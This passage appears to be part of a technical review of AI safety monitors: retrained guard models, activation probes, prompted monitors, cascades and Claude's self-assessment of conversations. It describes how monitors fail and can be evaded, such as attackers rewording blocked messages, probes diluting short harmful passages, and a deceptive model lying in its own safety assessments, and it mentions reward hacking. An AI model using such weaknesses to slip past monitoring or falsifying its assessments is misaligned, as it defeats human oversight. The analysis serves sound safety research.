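The importance weights start at 1 and then follow the average squared activation along each direction, scaled so that their mean stays at 1. Despite the method's name, the weights aren't the usual Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's answer responds to a change. A direction with large activations gets a large weight, even if it has no effect on the verdict.

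*λ* starts at 0.1 and is meant to rise when the Alpaca training and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions. Every 20 steps, the program calculates the cosine *s* between the two gradients and updates *λ*. The published rule simplifies to

*λ* ← *λ*(1 − 0.025*s*)

Since *s* lies between −1 and 1, each update changes *λ* by at most 2.5%. With nine updates in 188 steps, *λ* stays between about 0.08 and 0.125, so a fixed value would probably work about as well.

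The results for the original guard, the retrained guard and the guard retrained with the penalty were:

| | Original | Retrained | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusals out of 20** | | | |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| **Fisher discriminant score** | | | |
| Granite Guardian | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
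| WildGuard | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| **CKA with the original** | | | |
| Granite Guardian | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the prompts. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the internal measures predict a guard's behaviour, but after ordinary retraining, the Fisher score and the refusals moved in the same direction only for Granite Guardian. WildGuard's score rose while its refusals fell, and Llama Guard's score fell while its refusals rose. The internal measures also make the penalty look better than it is, because the researchers took them on the same prompts that the penalty uses in training.

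Hossain and colleagues also tested WildGuard on a larger set of attacks. The attack success rate was 9.2% before retraining, 17.1% after retraining without the penalty and 3.6% after retraining with it. These percentages are consistent with 36, 67 and 14 successes out of 392 prompts, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the improvement over the original guard to a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless text. But the penalty is smallest when the activations match the original guard's, and it does not reward moving the two classes further apart.

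### Refusal words, chat data and exact zeros

Refusals are an odd measure of a guard, whose job is to output a label. A correct "unsafe" from Llama Guard contains no refusal words, which probably explains why it started at 5%. By this measure, the Alpaca training tripled Llama Guard's refusals, although the paper describes its safety as partly degraded. Granite Guardian's 85% suggests that it was replying as a chatbot, as Young found a later Granite guard sometimes did. The test included no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

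With 20 prompts, each prompt accounts for 5 percentage points. Chance can't explain a fall from 17 refusals to none, but it could easily explain Llama Guard's rise from one to three.

Alpaca is a poor substitute for the data used to adapt a guard to a new field. A hospital, for example, would normally retrain its guard on medical conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Alpaca has no such labels and teaches a model to answer instructions, so the experiment is closer to turning a guard back into a chatbot. A company could still do this by mistake if it trained its guard on the same data as its AI agents.

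Granite Guardian's measurements after retraining may not be valid. Its Fisher score, its CKA, the distance between its class averages and the cosine similarity with its old activations were all 0.00. If training had only made all prompts look alike, the cosine similarity would probably not be zero. All four zeros, and the large drift of 48.64, are what the formulas would give if every activation were zero. A short LoRA run is unlikely to cancel a network's activations exactly, so it seems more likely that the analysis program recorded a numerical failure as zeros. Such a failure would also explain why none of the 20 outputs was usable.

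A CKA of zero is particularly strange because the usual calculation gives roughly *D*/(*D* + *n*) for two unrelated sets of random activations, where *D* is the number of values in each activation and *n* is the number of prompts. For 64 prompts and 4,096 values, the width of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, this is 0.98. Real activations are less random, so unrelated ones would score lower, but rarely exactly zero. Because unrelated activations can score this high, a CKA of 0.98 is weak evidence that the penalty restored the guard.

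The published version adds to the doubt. Its heat map of drift by layer has values for all four Granite layers with the penalty, but only for the last layer without it. A scatter plot of that last layer gives the distance between the class averages as 20.39 before retraining, 0.04 after retraining without the penalty and 2.80 after retraining with it, whereas the results table gives 12.19, 0.00 and 11.36. The penalty therefore restored 14% of the separation according to the plot, but 93% according to the table. The two sets of distances aren't comparable if the plot shows activations reduced to two dimensions, as it may, but Hossain and colleagues use both as evidence of recovery.

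If the ordinary run did crash, the 75% may only mean that the run with the penalty didn't crash. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would help settle this. The paper also announces tests of each part of the penalty and describes the guards as still useful in the new domain, but it reports no figures for either.

The WildGuard result is better evidence of real damage. Its main weakness is the judge, Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught only about a fifth of harmful prompts in Young's tests. If the judge read what WildGuard wrote, which is the usual method, the test measured whether WildGuard produced harmful text, not whether it flagged harmful prompts. The result still shows that a short run on harmless chat data can make a guard behave worse, so an operator should repeat the safety tests after any retraining. It does not show how often retraining on a company's own moderation data would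 do this.

### Are guards more brittle than general models?

To support the specialization hypothesis, Hossain and colleagues compare Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with a drop of about 55 points in general models. They cite *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) for the 55-point figure, but in that paper, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of harmful answers by only 26.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15.8 points for Llama 2 7B Chat.

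These figures measure harmful answers, whereas the 85 points measure missing refusals. On harmful answers, Granite Guardian stayed at 0%, and Llama Guard and WildGuard each rose by 5 points, or one prompt. By this measure the guards look less brittle than the general models, although Granite's outputs were useless. The fair test would be to retrain each guard's base model on the same examples and score it the same way as the guard.

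The hypothesis that Granite Guardian was more fragile because its safety information was more concentrated is plausible but unsupported. The study doesn't measure how concentrated a guard's safety information is. It could have done so by removing directions from the original guard one at a time until a probe could no longer tell harmful content from harmless. Hossain and colleagues instead cite the finding that 77% of Granite Guardian's activation change, measured as a ratio of lengths, lay within the safety subspace. If the retrained activations were all zero, that figure would only describe where the original activations lay. Granite Guardian was also the smallest of the three guards, which could make it more fragile for other reasons.

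### Retraining for agent records

Pham and colleagues retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard, updating all 0.6 billion weights at a learning rate five times as high as Hossain and colleagues used. On the eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points, and the largest drop was about one point.

They took 1,000 cases from four public safety collections and had a language model rewrite each one in other formats: conversations, records of a single AI agent at work and records of several agents working together. A request to leak private data might become a record in which an agent sends the data to the wrong person. Including the original prompts and responses, the dataset had 8,482 examples. About 70% were agent records, split almost evenly between safe and unsafe.

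The training objective has three parts. The first is the ordinary classification error. The second is a contrastive loss, which gives two versions of the same case similar internal representations if they have the same label, and pushes all other pairs apart. If *z*<sub>i</sub> is the representation of one example, scaled to length 1, and *z*<sub>p</sub> is that of its partner, the loss is

−ln [exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>·*z*<sub>p</sub>/0.07) / Σ<sub>a</sub> exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>·*z*<sub>a</sub>/0.07)]

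The sum runs over the partner and the other examples in the batch. A batch holds two versions each of 16 cases, so an example typically has one partner and 30 others to be distinguished from. If its similarity is 0.8 to the partner and 0.6 to all the others, the loss is 1.0. If its similarity to the others falls to 0.4, the loss drops to 0.09. The loss also pushes apart safe and unsafe records made from the same case, which discourages the guard from judging by topic alone.

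The last part is a calibration loss. It compares the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version, *c*, with the average probability *r* that it gives the right label on the other versions with the same label:

penalty = 0.2 × max(0, *c* − *r* − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, *r* − *c* − 0.05)²

If the guard is 95% confident about an agent record but assigns the right label a probability of only 60% on the matching prompt, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. The penalty for the opposite mismatch is half as large, because an operator can send uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

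Pham and colleagues tested the guard on ATBench, on PolicyGuardBench and on DynaBench, in which the monitor judges interactions under a policy supplied with each one. They also trained versions without the extra losses:

| | ATBench F1 | PolicyGuardBench F1 | DynaBench F1 | Average F1 | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 32.8 |
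| With calibration loss | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| With contrastive loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| With both | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 7.9 |

Ordinary training on the new data produced about 70% of the gain in F1. The contrastive loss added most of the rest, and the calibration loss made the confidence scores usable. The researchers chose a confidence threshold meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases by itself. On the new tests, the full version decided 73% to 78%, compared with 34% to 42% without the calibration loss.

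The F1 scores call for some caution. If half the items in ATBench and PolicyGuardBench are harmful, a guard that flags everything can score about as well, and the paper reports neither AUROC nor false positive rates. The retrained guard has also lost some functions by design, including Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict, because its new output layer can answer only "safe" or "unsafe".

### Why related data may make the difference

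Pham and colleagues trained the guard on the same task in new formats, so the features it already used to recognise harm remained useful. Training on Alpaca did not require the guards to keep those features. About 18% of Pham and colleagues' examples were ordinary prompts and responses, so retraining also included the guard's old task.

This practice makes the retention tests somewhat easy, because six of the eight came from collections that also supplied training cases. On the other two, the score fell by 0.69 points on OpenAI's moderation set and rose by 0.14 on SafeRLHF, so the guard also retained its performance outside its training collections. But none of the eight tests measures general knowledge or the ability to follow a new instruction. Pham and colleagues also don't report retention for the versions without the extra losses, so it's unclear whether the contrastive training preserved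 the old performance or the choice of data was enough.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of updates to a guard with 1.7 billion weights in commercial use at the security company Sangfor. Each round added examples of one new threat, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese, in both harmful and harmless versions. The company then trained a new guard from the base model on all the data so far. Over the six rounds, F1 rose on five of six general safety tests and fell by 0.24 points on the other.

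Ming and colleagues also tried updating the finished guard further with LoRA instead of starting afresh. The updated guard scored at most one point below Sangfor's original guard on the same six tests, and sometimes scored higher. Repeated fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to ruin a guard when the new examples resemble its task.

The mix of labels matters as well. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, introduced that LoRA method and tested it on a guard with 137 million weights. They updated the guard on jailbreak prompts that were all unsafe, then tested it on 954 familiar prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. F1 was 0.852 after LoRA updates and 0.800 after updates to all the weights. If "unsafe" is the positive class, as is usual, a guard that flagged every prompt would score

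2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 0.803

The fully updated guard may therefore have flagged nearly everything while catching 100% of the new attacks. Llama Guard 3 8B also had a median F1 of 0.80 after LoRA updates, so it may have done the same. An operator who looked only at F1 and the share of attacks caught could mistake such over-flagging for a successful update.

No study has yet retrained the same guard separately on chat data, one-sided safety data and balanced safety data while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment would show how much of the difference between the results of Hossain and colleagues and those of Pham and colleagues comes from the data.

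Some researchers avoid retraining the finished guard. Mo and colleagues propose training a separate expert model for each new threat, freezing the existing experts and updating only the router that chooses between them. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guard whose weights stay fixed while a memory of users' corrections guides its later decisions. Neither approach can overwrite what the old guard learned, but the verdict could still be wrong if the router sends a familiar threat to the wrong expert or the memory contains a bad correction.

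## Monitors that leave the general model unchanged

Prompted monitors and probes use a general model without changing its weights. If fine-tuning erodes general understanding, these monitors should do better on unfamiliar inputs than a fine-tuned copy of the same model. Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion predicts something similar when a developer trains only the head. The evidence is mixed. In the closest comparisons, one fully fine-tuned model beat a probe on the same model, but another seems to have done worse than its prompted version when false alarms had to be rare.

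### How a probe works

Suppose that a text has *S* tokens and that **a**<sub>s</sub> is one layer's list of activations for token *s*, which has 8,192 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B. A mean probe computes

score = *σ*( (1/*S*) Σ<sub>s</sub> *θ*·**a**<sub>s</sub> )

The dot product *θ*·**a**<sub>s</sub> multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results. Training changes only these weights, *θ*. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns the average into a number between 0 and 1.

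A mean probe can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose that five tokens out of 100 score +4 and the other 95 score −1. The average is (20 − 95)/100 = −0.75, which gives a score of 0.32, and the probe passes the text at a threshold of 0.5. An attention probe has a second list of weights, *θ*<sub>q</sub>, which sets how much each token counts:

score = *σ*( Σ<sub>s</sub> *w*<sub>s</sub> (*θ*<sub>v</sub>·**a**<sub>s</sub>) ), where *w*<sub>s</sub> = exp(*θ*<sub>q</sub>·**a**<sub>s</sub>) / Σ<sub>r</sub> exp(*θ*<sub>q</sub>·**a**<sub>r</sub>)

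If *θ*<sub>q</sub>·**a**<sub>s</sub> is 3 for the five harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The weighted average is then 1.57 and the score is 0.83, so the probe flags the text.

Cunningham and colleagues handled long texts differently. They trained a mean probe, then used its weights to score each token separately and kept a running average in which every new token counts for half. The final score is the highest value this average reaches. A single token scoring 1 among zeros gives 0.5, and four in a row give 0.94, anywhere in the text. This probe did much better than the plain mean probe, which did worse than even the smallest guard they tested.

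### Probes against prompted and fine-tuned monitors

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison of the three approaches. Its monitors are meant to detect "high-stakes" exchanges, in which a model's answers or actions could lead to significant harm. The researchers used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples in four languages, then tested the monitors on six other datasets, including medical notes, records of tool use, statements about mental health and prompts written to attack chatbots. Half of the items in each test set were high-stakes.

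They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. For the prompted monitors, they compared the probabilities of a "high-stakes" and a "low-stakes" answer, using the best of four prompt templates. For the fine-tuned monitors, they replaced the output layer with a new classification head and trained all the weights. According to the theory of feature distortion, this combination should do the most damage on unfamiliar inputs.

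The table shows the average AUROC across the six test sets. McKenzie and colleagues plot the fine-tuned scores but don't give the numbers, so some cells show only whether a monitor did better or worse than the attention probe on the 70B model, which scored 0.916. Blank cells are combinations they didn't test.

| Model | Probe | Prompted | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | Above 0.916 |
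| Gemma 3 12B | | Below 0.916 | Below 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.913 | Above 0.916 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | |

The prediction fails for Llama 3.1 8B. Full fine-tuning beat both prompting and probing the same model, even though all the test sets differed from the training data. It also beat a probe on a model almost nine times as large.

The probe's advantage over prompting is uncertain, though, because the paper contains a second set of prompted scores. In a comparison with monitors that reason before answering, ordinary prompting scores 0.916 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.970 with Llama 3.3 70B. On those figures, prompting beats the probe on both models, and fine-tuning may have added very little to the 8B model.

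Results for Gemma 3 12B give the prediction some support. At a 1% false positive rate, the fine-tuned Gemma caught fewer high-stakes cases than the probes, while the larger prompted monitors, apparently including the prompted Gemma, caught more than the probes. So fine-tuning probably made this model worse at the strict threshold that many services need.

Fine-tuning itself may not be the cause, because Gemma's results depended heavily on batch size, the number of examples processed before each weight update. McKenzie and colleagues found that, with the same base model and training data, its AUROC on the tool-use records was around 0.9 with a batch size of 8 but below 0.7 with 256. That difference is larger than any in the table. They used the better setting but suspect that more tuning of the training settings would have helped Gemma further. A developer could easily mistake the effect of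 a badly chosen batch size for a general effect of fine-tuning.

None of the monitors was accurate enough to block messages by itself. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. But the probe needs only about a millionth of the computation of a separate monitor based on Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 16,000 arithmetic operations per token compared with 16 billion. The probe's figure assumes that the service is already running the 70B model to answer users.

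The labels may have favoured the trained monitors. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and also labelled the test sets, so the probes and fine-tuned models could learn how GPT-4o applied the label "high-stakes", whereas the prompted models had only a short instruction. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but the concept is vague. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.960, slightly below the prompted Llama 3.3 70B's 0.970, despite being a much more capable model. McKenzie and colleagues think this is partly because models interpret "high-stakes" differently.

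The probes also generalised unevenly, which the averages obscure. McKenzie and colleagues kept two of the six test sets out of development. On one, a multilingual collection of attack prompts, the probes beat every other monitor except the prompted 70B model. On the other, the statements about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly every other monitor, and the researchers couldn't explain why. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe will work on a new kind of text just because the underlying model can understand it.

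Adding 32 labelled examples from the same source as the test texts significantly improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70B model. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned monitors the same extra data, so this result can't show which kind of monitor adapts better.

### Shortcuts and fixed questions

A probe can still learn shortcuts when the model is unchanged. The model's activations contain information about both a text's wording and its meaning, and the probe can rely on whichever predicts the training labels. The earlier calculation about alarming words applies even more directly to probes than to guards, because a probe can't change the features it receives.

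McKenzie and colleagues tried to prevent this. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied too much on particular words to signal high stakes. They changed the way they generated the examples and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. Their probe did far better than a classifier based on word statistics, so it had learned something about meaning. But it still made some crude mistakes:

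- It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. When the researchers deleted "emergency", it passed the question.
- It could miss requests that put ethical language around a crime, such as advocating "responsible money laundering".
- It gave a lower score to a request for instructions on harassing people when the same message began by asking for a Barcelona itinerary.

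The attention weights show how one of these errors arises. The word "jammer" had a high danger score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it passed the message. The language model may well have represented the danger correctly. These examples come from about 100 prompts written to find weaknesses, so they don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary traffic.

Unlike a prompted monitor, a probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. An operator who wants to detect something else has to collect new labels and train again. For example, a probe for harmful requests can't be used to check whether a user is French, as Martin and Roger did with their monitors. The unchanged model can still follow a new policy, but a probe doesn't use that ability.

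### Retraining the last layers

A probe may be too simple to use all the information in the activations. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer makes the monitor more flexible.

Cunningham and colleagues compared partly and fully retrained versions of the same large model on requests for help with biological weapons. Their harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions, some using disguises absent from the training data, and 2,500 successful attacks by human testers. Retraining one layer worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly change the result. All the partly retrained versions did slightly worse than the fully retrained one.

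Full fine-tuning therefore did no visible harm on these unfamiliar prompts. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues, who also found that training the whole network was more accurate when the test data closely resembled the training data. Cunningham and colleagues changed the disguise and the source of the prompts but kept the subject, biological weapons. A test on agent records or another kind of harm might have given a different result.

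The partly retrained models also matched smaller, fully trained guards on the test prompts despite having significantly higher error on familiar validation data, so they generalised better for a given score on familiar text. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the larger underlying model rather than the frozen layers. If they are right, the best reason to reuse the main model is that it lets the monitor use a much larger model than the operator could afford to run separately.

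### Asking the question before probing

A developer can also combine a probe with a prompt by adding a question after the text, such as "Does this text contain violence?", and training the probe on the model's activations at the last token. By that token the model has processed both the text and the question, so information relevant to the answer should be easier to find there.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-4o. To test transfer, they trained probes for harassment and violence on one kind of text and tested them on another, switching either from English to another language or between single messages and longer conversations. Among probes equally accurate on familiar text, those with a question did at least as well as ordinary probes on unfamiliar text in all four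 cases. A method that first used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into more interpretable features did worse than an ordinary probe in two of the four.

The question helped most when there were few labelled examples. With enough examples, all the probes could beat GPT-4o's own yes/no answers. Their advantage was largest in judging whether GPT-4o had answered a factual question correctly. The activations evidently contained information about errors that GPT-4o didn't report when asked directly. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into their prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering, so they think their results underestimate what prompting can do.

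They didn't fine-tune GPT-4o for comparison. They mention only that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on different data and more of it, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. This anecdote is another reason to doubt that an unchanged model is always the better monitor. They also trained a separate probe for each task, so their results don't show whether an old probe would still work if an operator changed the question.

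Adding a question to a probe requires more computation, because the model has to process extra tokens. In Tillman and Mossing's setup, the model also had to process the whole text again in a new format. Cunningham and colleagues added their question directly to the user's prompt and put the extra computation at about 3% of the main model's, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary probe.

Developers now use probes to detect more than harmful requests. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the company's probes can detect reward hacking in real time. In reward hacking, a model earns a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour.

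### Cascades from cheap to costly monitors

A probe that raises many false alarms can still be useful as the first stage of a cascade, where a more accurate monitor checks whatever the probe flags. Anthropic points out that the first monitor can then have a higher false positive rate without annoying users, because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal.

Almost all traffic is harmless, so the cost of a cascade depends mainly on the share *f* of harmless messages that the first monitor passes on:

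total cost = first-stage cost + *f* × second-stage cost

If the first stage is a probe that adds 0.1% to the main model's computation, the second is a guard as large as the main model, and *f* is 5%, together they add 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1%. Running the large guard on everything would add 100%. Cunningham and colleagues used cascades like this to cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades were even slightly more accurate than the large guard alone, probably because the two monitors made different mistakes and a false alarm required both to misclassify the same harmless message.

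McKenzie and colleagues had the second monitor read only the texts on which the probe was least certain, then averaged the two scores. Combining the probe with the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 40% of the texts was as accurate as using Llama alone on all of them. They chose the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, a rule they don't recommend for deployment. It makes sense when half the texts are high-stakes, but in real traffic the median message is plainly harmless, so an operator would need another rule.

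In a cascade like Cunningham and colleagues', the second monitor can't catch harmful messages that the first, a probe, misses. If the probe passes on 95% of harmful messages and the second monitor catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. On an unfamiliar kind of text, the probe might pass on only half the harmful messages, and then the system can't catch more than half, however good the second monitor's language understanding is. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by finding harmful messages that the probe misses.

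### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic now has its Claude models assess conversations in ordinary use. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then outputs an assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

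The method takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, so it can continue without processing those tokens again. If a conversation has 4,000 tokens and the instruction and assessment add 40, the model processes 1% more tokens. A separate guard would have to process all 4,000 tokens and usually a long policy as well. 凤凰网 reports that the computation measured in real traffic was less than 2% of Claude's.

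Self-assessment does change the model somewhat, however, because a short instruction can't hold a full policy and Claude has to learn the policy beforehand. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first read the complete safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude to reproduce. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for a readable format, the right verdict and categories, a correct statement of whether it had refused, and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

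In the first stage, Anthropic computed the training error only on the assessment, not on the conversation before it. Martin and Roger similarly trained only on the answer digit, and their models kept their general scores. Self-assessment is therefore best seen as a test of a general model that has learned monitoring as one skill among many, rather than one that has not been trained to monitor.

At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic expect self-assessment to improve with each new model, because the model that had the conversation also assesses it. 凤凰网 reports a test on four model sizes that supports this. At the same false positive rate, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest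 caught 96%. A guard built on a small fixed model wouldn't improve when the main model did.

The method also seems to work on unfamiliar harms. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This resembles the transfer between kinds of harm that Martin and Roger found. The verdict can also change with the instruction. If an administrator states that a user has permission to look for weaknesses in a particular system, Claude stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on others. Text monitors that kept answering the question they were trained on would probably fail this test.

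The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, not the share of harmful conversations caught. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are truly harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 500 harmless ones. Self-assessment then flags 78% of those 1,300, or 1,014, and misses 286. If all 286 were harmful, and self-assessment also missed the 200 harmful conversations that the classifier missed, it caught only 51% of the harmful conversations. If all 286 were harmless and self-assessment caught those 200, it caught every harmful conversation, yet the comparison would count the 200 as false positives.

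Two models also agree more easily when one has learned from the other. Claude's training rewarded it for matching a stronger Claude model's judgements, so the two probably share some mistakes. Still, there is some evidence that self-assessment does more than imitate the stronger model. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 gives the example of a single business customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. These discoveries don't show how much misuse all the methods still miss.

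Anthropic's system groups self-assessment flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to the company's safety staff. It doesn't use the flags to block messages as they arrive. In a test reported by 凤凰网, real-time blocking lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages the system blocked and keep rewording them.

Grouping also makes a 1% false positive rate more tolerable. If false alarms were independent, a harmless account with 20 conversations a day would get at least three flags on about one day in 1,000. An account with five harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of a flag, would get at least three flags 93% of the time. But false alarms aren't independent, since a security researcher may ask similar questions all day. This is one reason the stated permissions are useful.

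The known limits come partly from training. 凤凰网 notes that Claude can inherit the stronger model's blind spots, and that a future model able to deceive users could also lie in its assessments. Tillman and Mossing had raised a similar concern about any monitor that shares its weights with the model it monitors, because the monitoring question could trigger deception. A probe that reads activations from the original conversation avoids that risk, since the model never receives a question about safety.

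## Training methods that limit the loss

Prompted monitors and probes leave the general model unchanged, but developers who want the accuracy of fine-tuning can try to limit how much general understanding the model loses. They can train for less time, mix in general data, train on answers the model wrote itself, or divide the work among several guards. Many of the best experiments on these methods used chat models or unrelated tasks, so how well they work for monitors is partly a guess.

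### Less training

Stopping training sooner takes the least compute of these methods. It can limit the loss because each extra update can disturb old abilities and usually adds less to the new one than the update before. Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data*, tried it on an encoder with 149 million weights. The encoder judges whether two questions mean the same thing, so that a chatbot service can reuse an earlier answer. They trained it on 323,491 pairs of questions from Quora, then measured precision (the share of its matches that were correct) on new Quora questions and on medical ones.

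| Change in precision, in points | Quora | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Six passes through the data | +22 | −8 |
| One pass, with limited gradients | +20 | +4 |

The short run kept nearly all of the gain on Quora with about a sixth of the computation, and the loss on medical questions disappeared.

But Gill and colleagues changed two settings at once. In the short run they also capped the gradient norm for each batch at 0.5, scaling down any gradient that exceeded it. The number of passes probably mattered more, since their optimiser, Adam, already rescales each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradients. The medical test has only 610 pairs, and the encoder would have matched a little over half of them, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points. So the gain of 4 points could be chance, but the loss of 8 probably isn't. Part of the loss might also come from a misplaced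 cut-off, because precision depends on how similar two questions must be to count as a match.

Some evidence supports shorter training for monitors too. Edman and colleagues' hate speech model got worse in other languages after the full training but not after a much smaller run.

Developers often decide when to stop training by testing the model on held-out examples. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, did this for guard models at JPMorgan Chase, testing every ten steps and keeping the best saved version. Their held-out examples had the same mix as the training data, so the procedure can catch overfitting but not worse performance on unfamiliar text. To catch both, a developer would have to add unfamiliar texts and some questions unrelated to harm. Stopping early also doesn't help with every fault, as the three-weight example of feature distortion showed.

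### Merging the guard with its base model

A developer can also undo part of the training afterwards, by averaging the guard's weights with those of its base model:

*θ*<sub>merged</sub> = (1 − *λ*)*θ*<sub>base</sub> + *λ* *θ*<sub>guard</sub>

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the guard, and *λ* = 0 gives the base model. For a guard trained with LoRA, the formula reduces to *W* + *λBA*, so merging only requires multiplying the added product *BA* by *λ*.

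A rough calculation shows why a model partway between the original and the fine-tuned one can be a good compromise. Suppose the error on each task grows with the square of the distance from the weights that suit it best. Halfway between the two models, the damage to the old tasks is a quarter of what full fine-tuning causes (0.5² = 0.25), and three quarters of the gain on the new task remains.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned chat models on reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use. Fine-tuning made the models comply with more harmful requests, and Llama 3 8B also got worse at following the instructions in IFEval. Merging the fine-tuned model with the original brought its IFEval scores back close to their original level. The merged models often complied with about as few harmful requests as the originals,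 while doing at least as well on the new task as the fine-tuned ones. Merging needs no new data or training, only a validation set for choosing the merging weight *λ*.

These were chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, not guards. A guard's scores would shift as *λ* changes, so its developer would have to reset the cut-off for each value. Merging is also a problem for an encoder with a new classification layer, because its base model has no matching layer.

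### Replay

Replay means mixing examples of old tasks into the new training data, so an update that damages an old ability also raises the training error. But developers who fine-tune an open model rarely have its original training data, so they have to find a substitute.

Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the model itself to generate the requests for their replay data. They gave Llama 3 70B only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued with a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way. For each request, Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 72B wrote three answers each and graded all nine, and Ding and Wang kept the answer with the highest average grade. They then trained Llama on a mix of 83% replay data and 17% medical questions. For comparison, they replaced the replay data with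 public instruction datasets.

| Replay data | Average of four general tests | Hard maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama before fine-tuning) | 39.00 | 23.34 |
| Llama's requests, best of nine answers | 39.21 | 23.29 |
| Llama's requests and its own first answers | 38.81 | 23.11 |
| Evol-Instruct, the best public collection | 38.81 | 22.30 |
| GenQA, the worst public collection | 35.91 | 15.41 |

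The choice of replay data matters, since the maths score fell by a third with GenQA. Llama's own first answers did as well on average as the best public collection, so a developer can get most of the benefit without GPT-4. Ding and Wang attribute the difference to the mix of requests. Llama's own requests include many coding, maths and reasoning problems, which are too rare in many public collections.

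Their tables include neither a run without replay nor the medical scores. The experiment can therefore rank kinds of replay data, but it can't show how much replay helped or how much it hurt performance on the medical task. They also trained for a single pass at a very low learning rate, so the model might have lost little even without replay. The method needs a lot of data. It uses nearly five general examples for each medical one, and the full version requires 900,000 answers and 2.7 million grades.

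Martin and Roger provide the best evidence for text monitors. After the classification training, they added a stage of training on general instructions, which largely removed sticking and overflowing.

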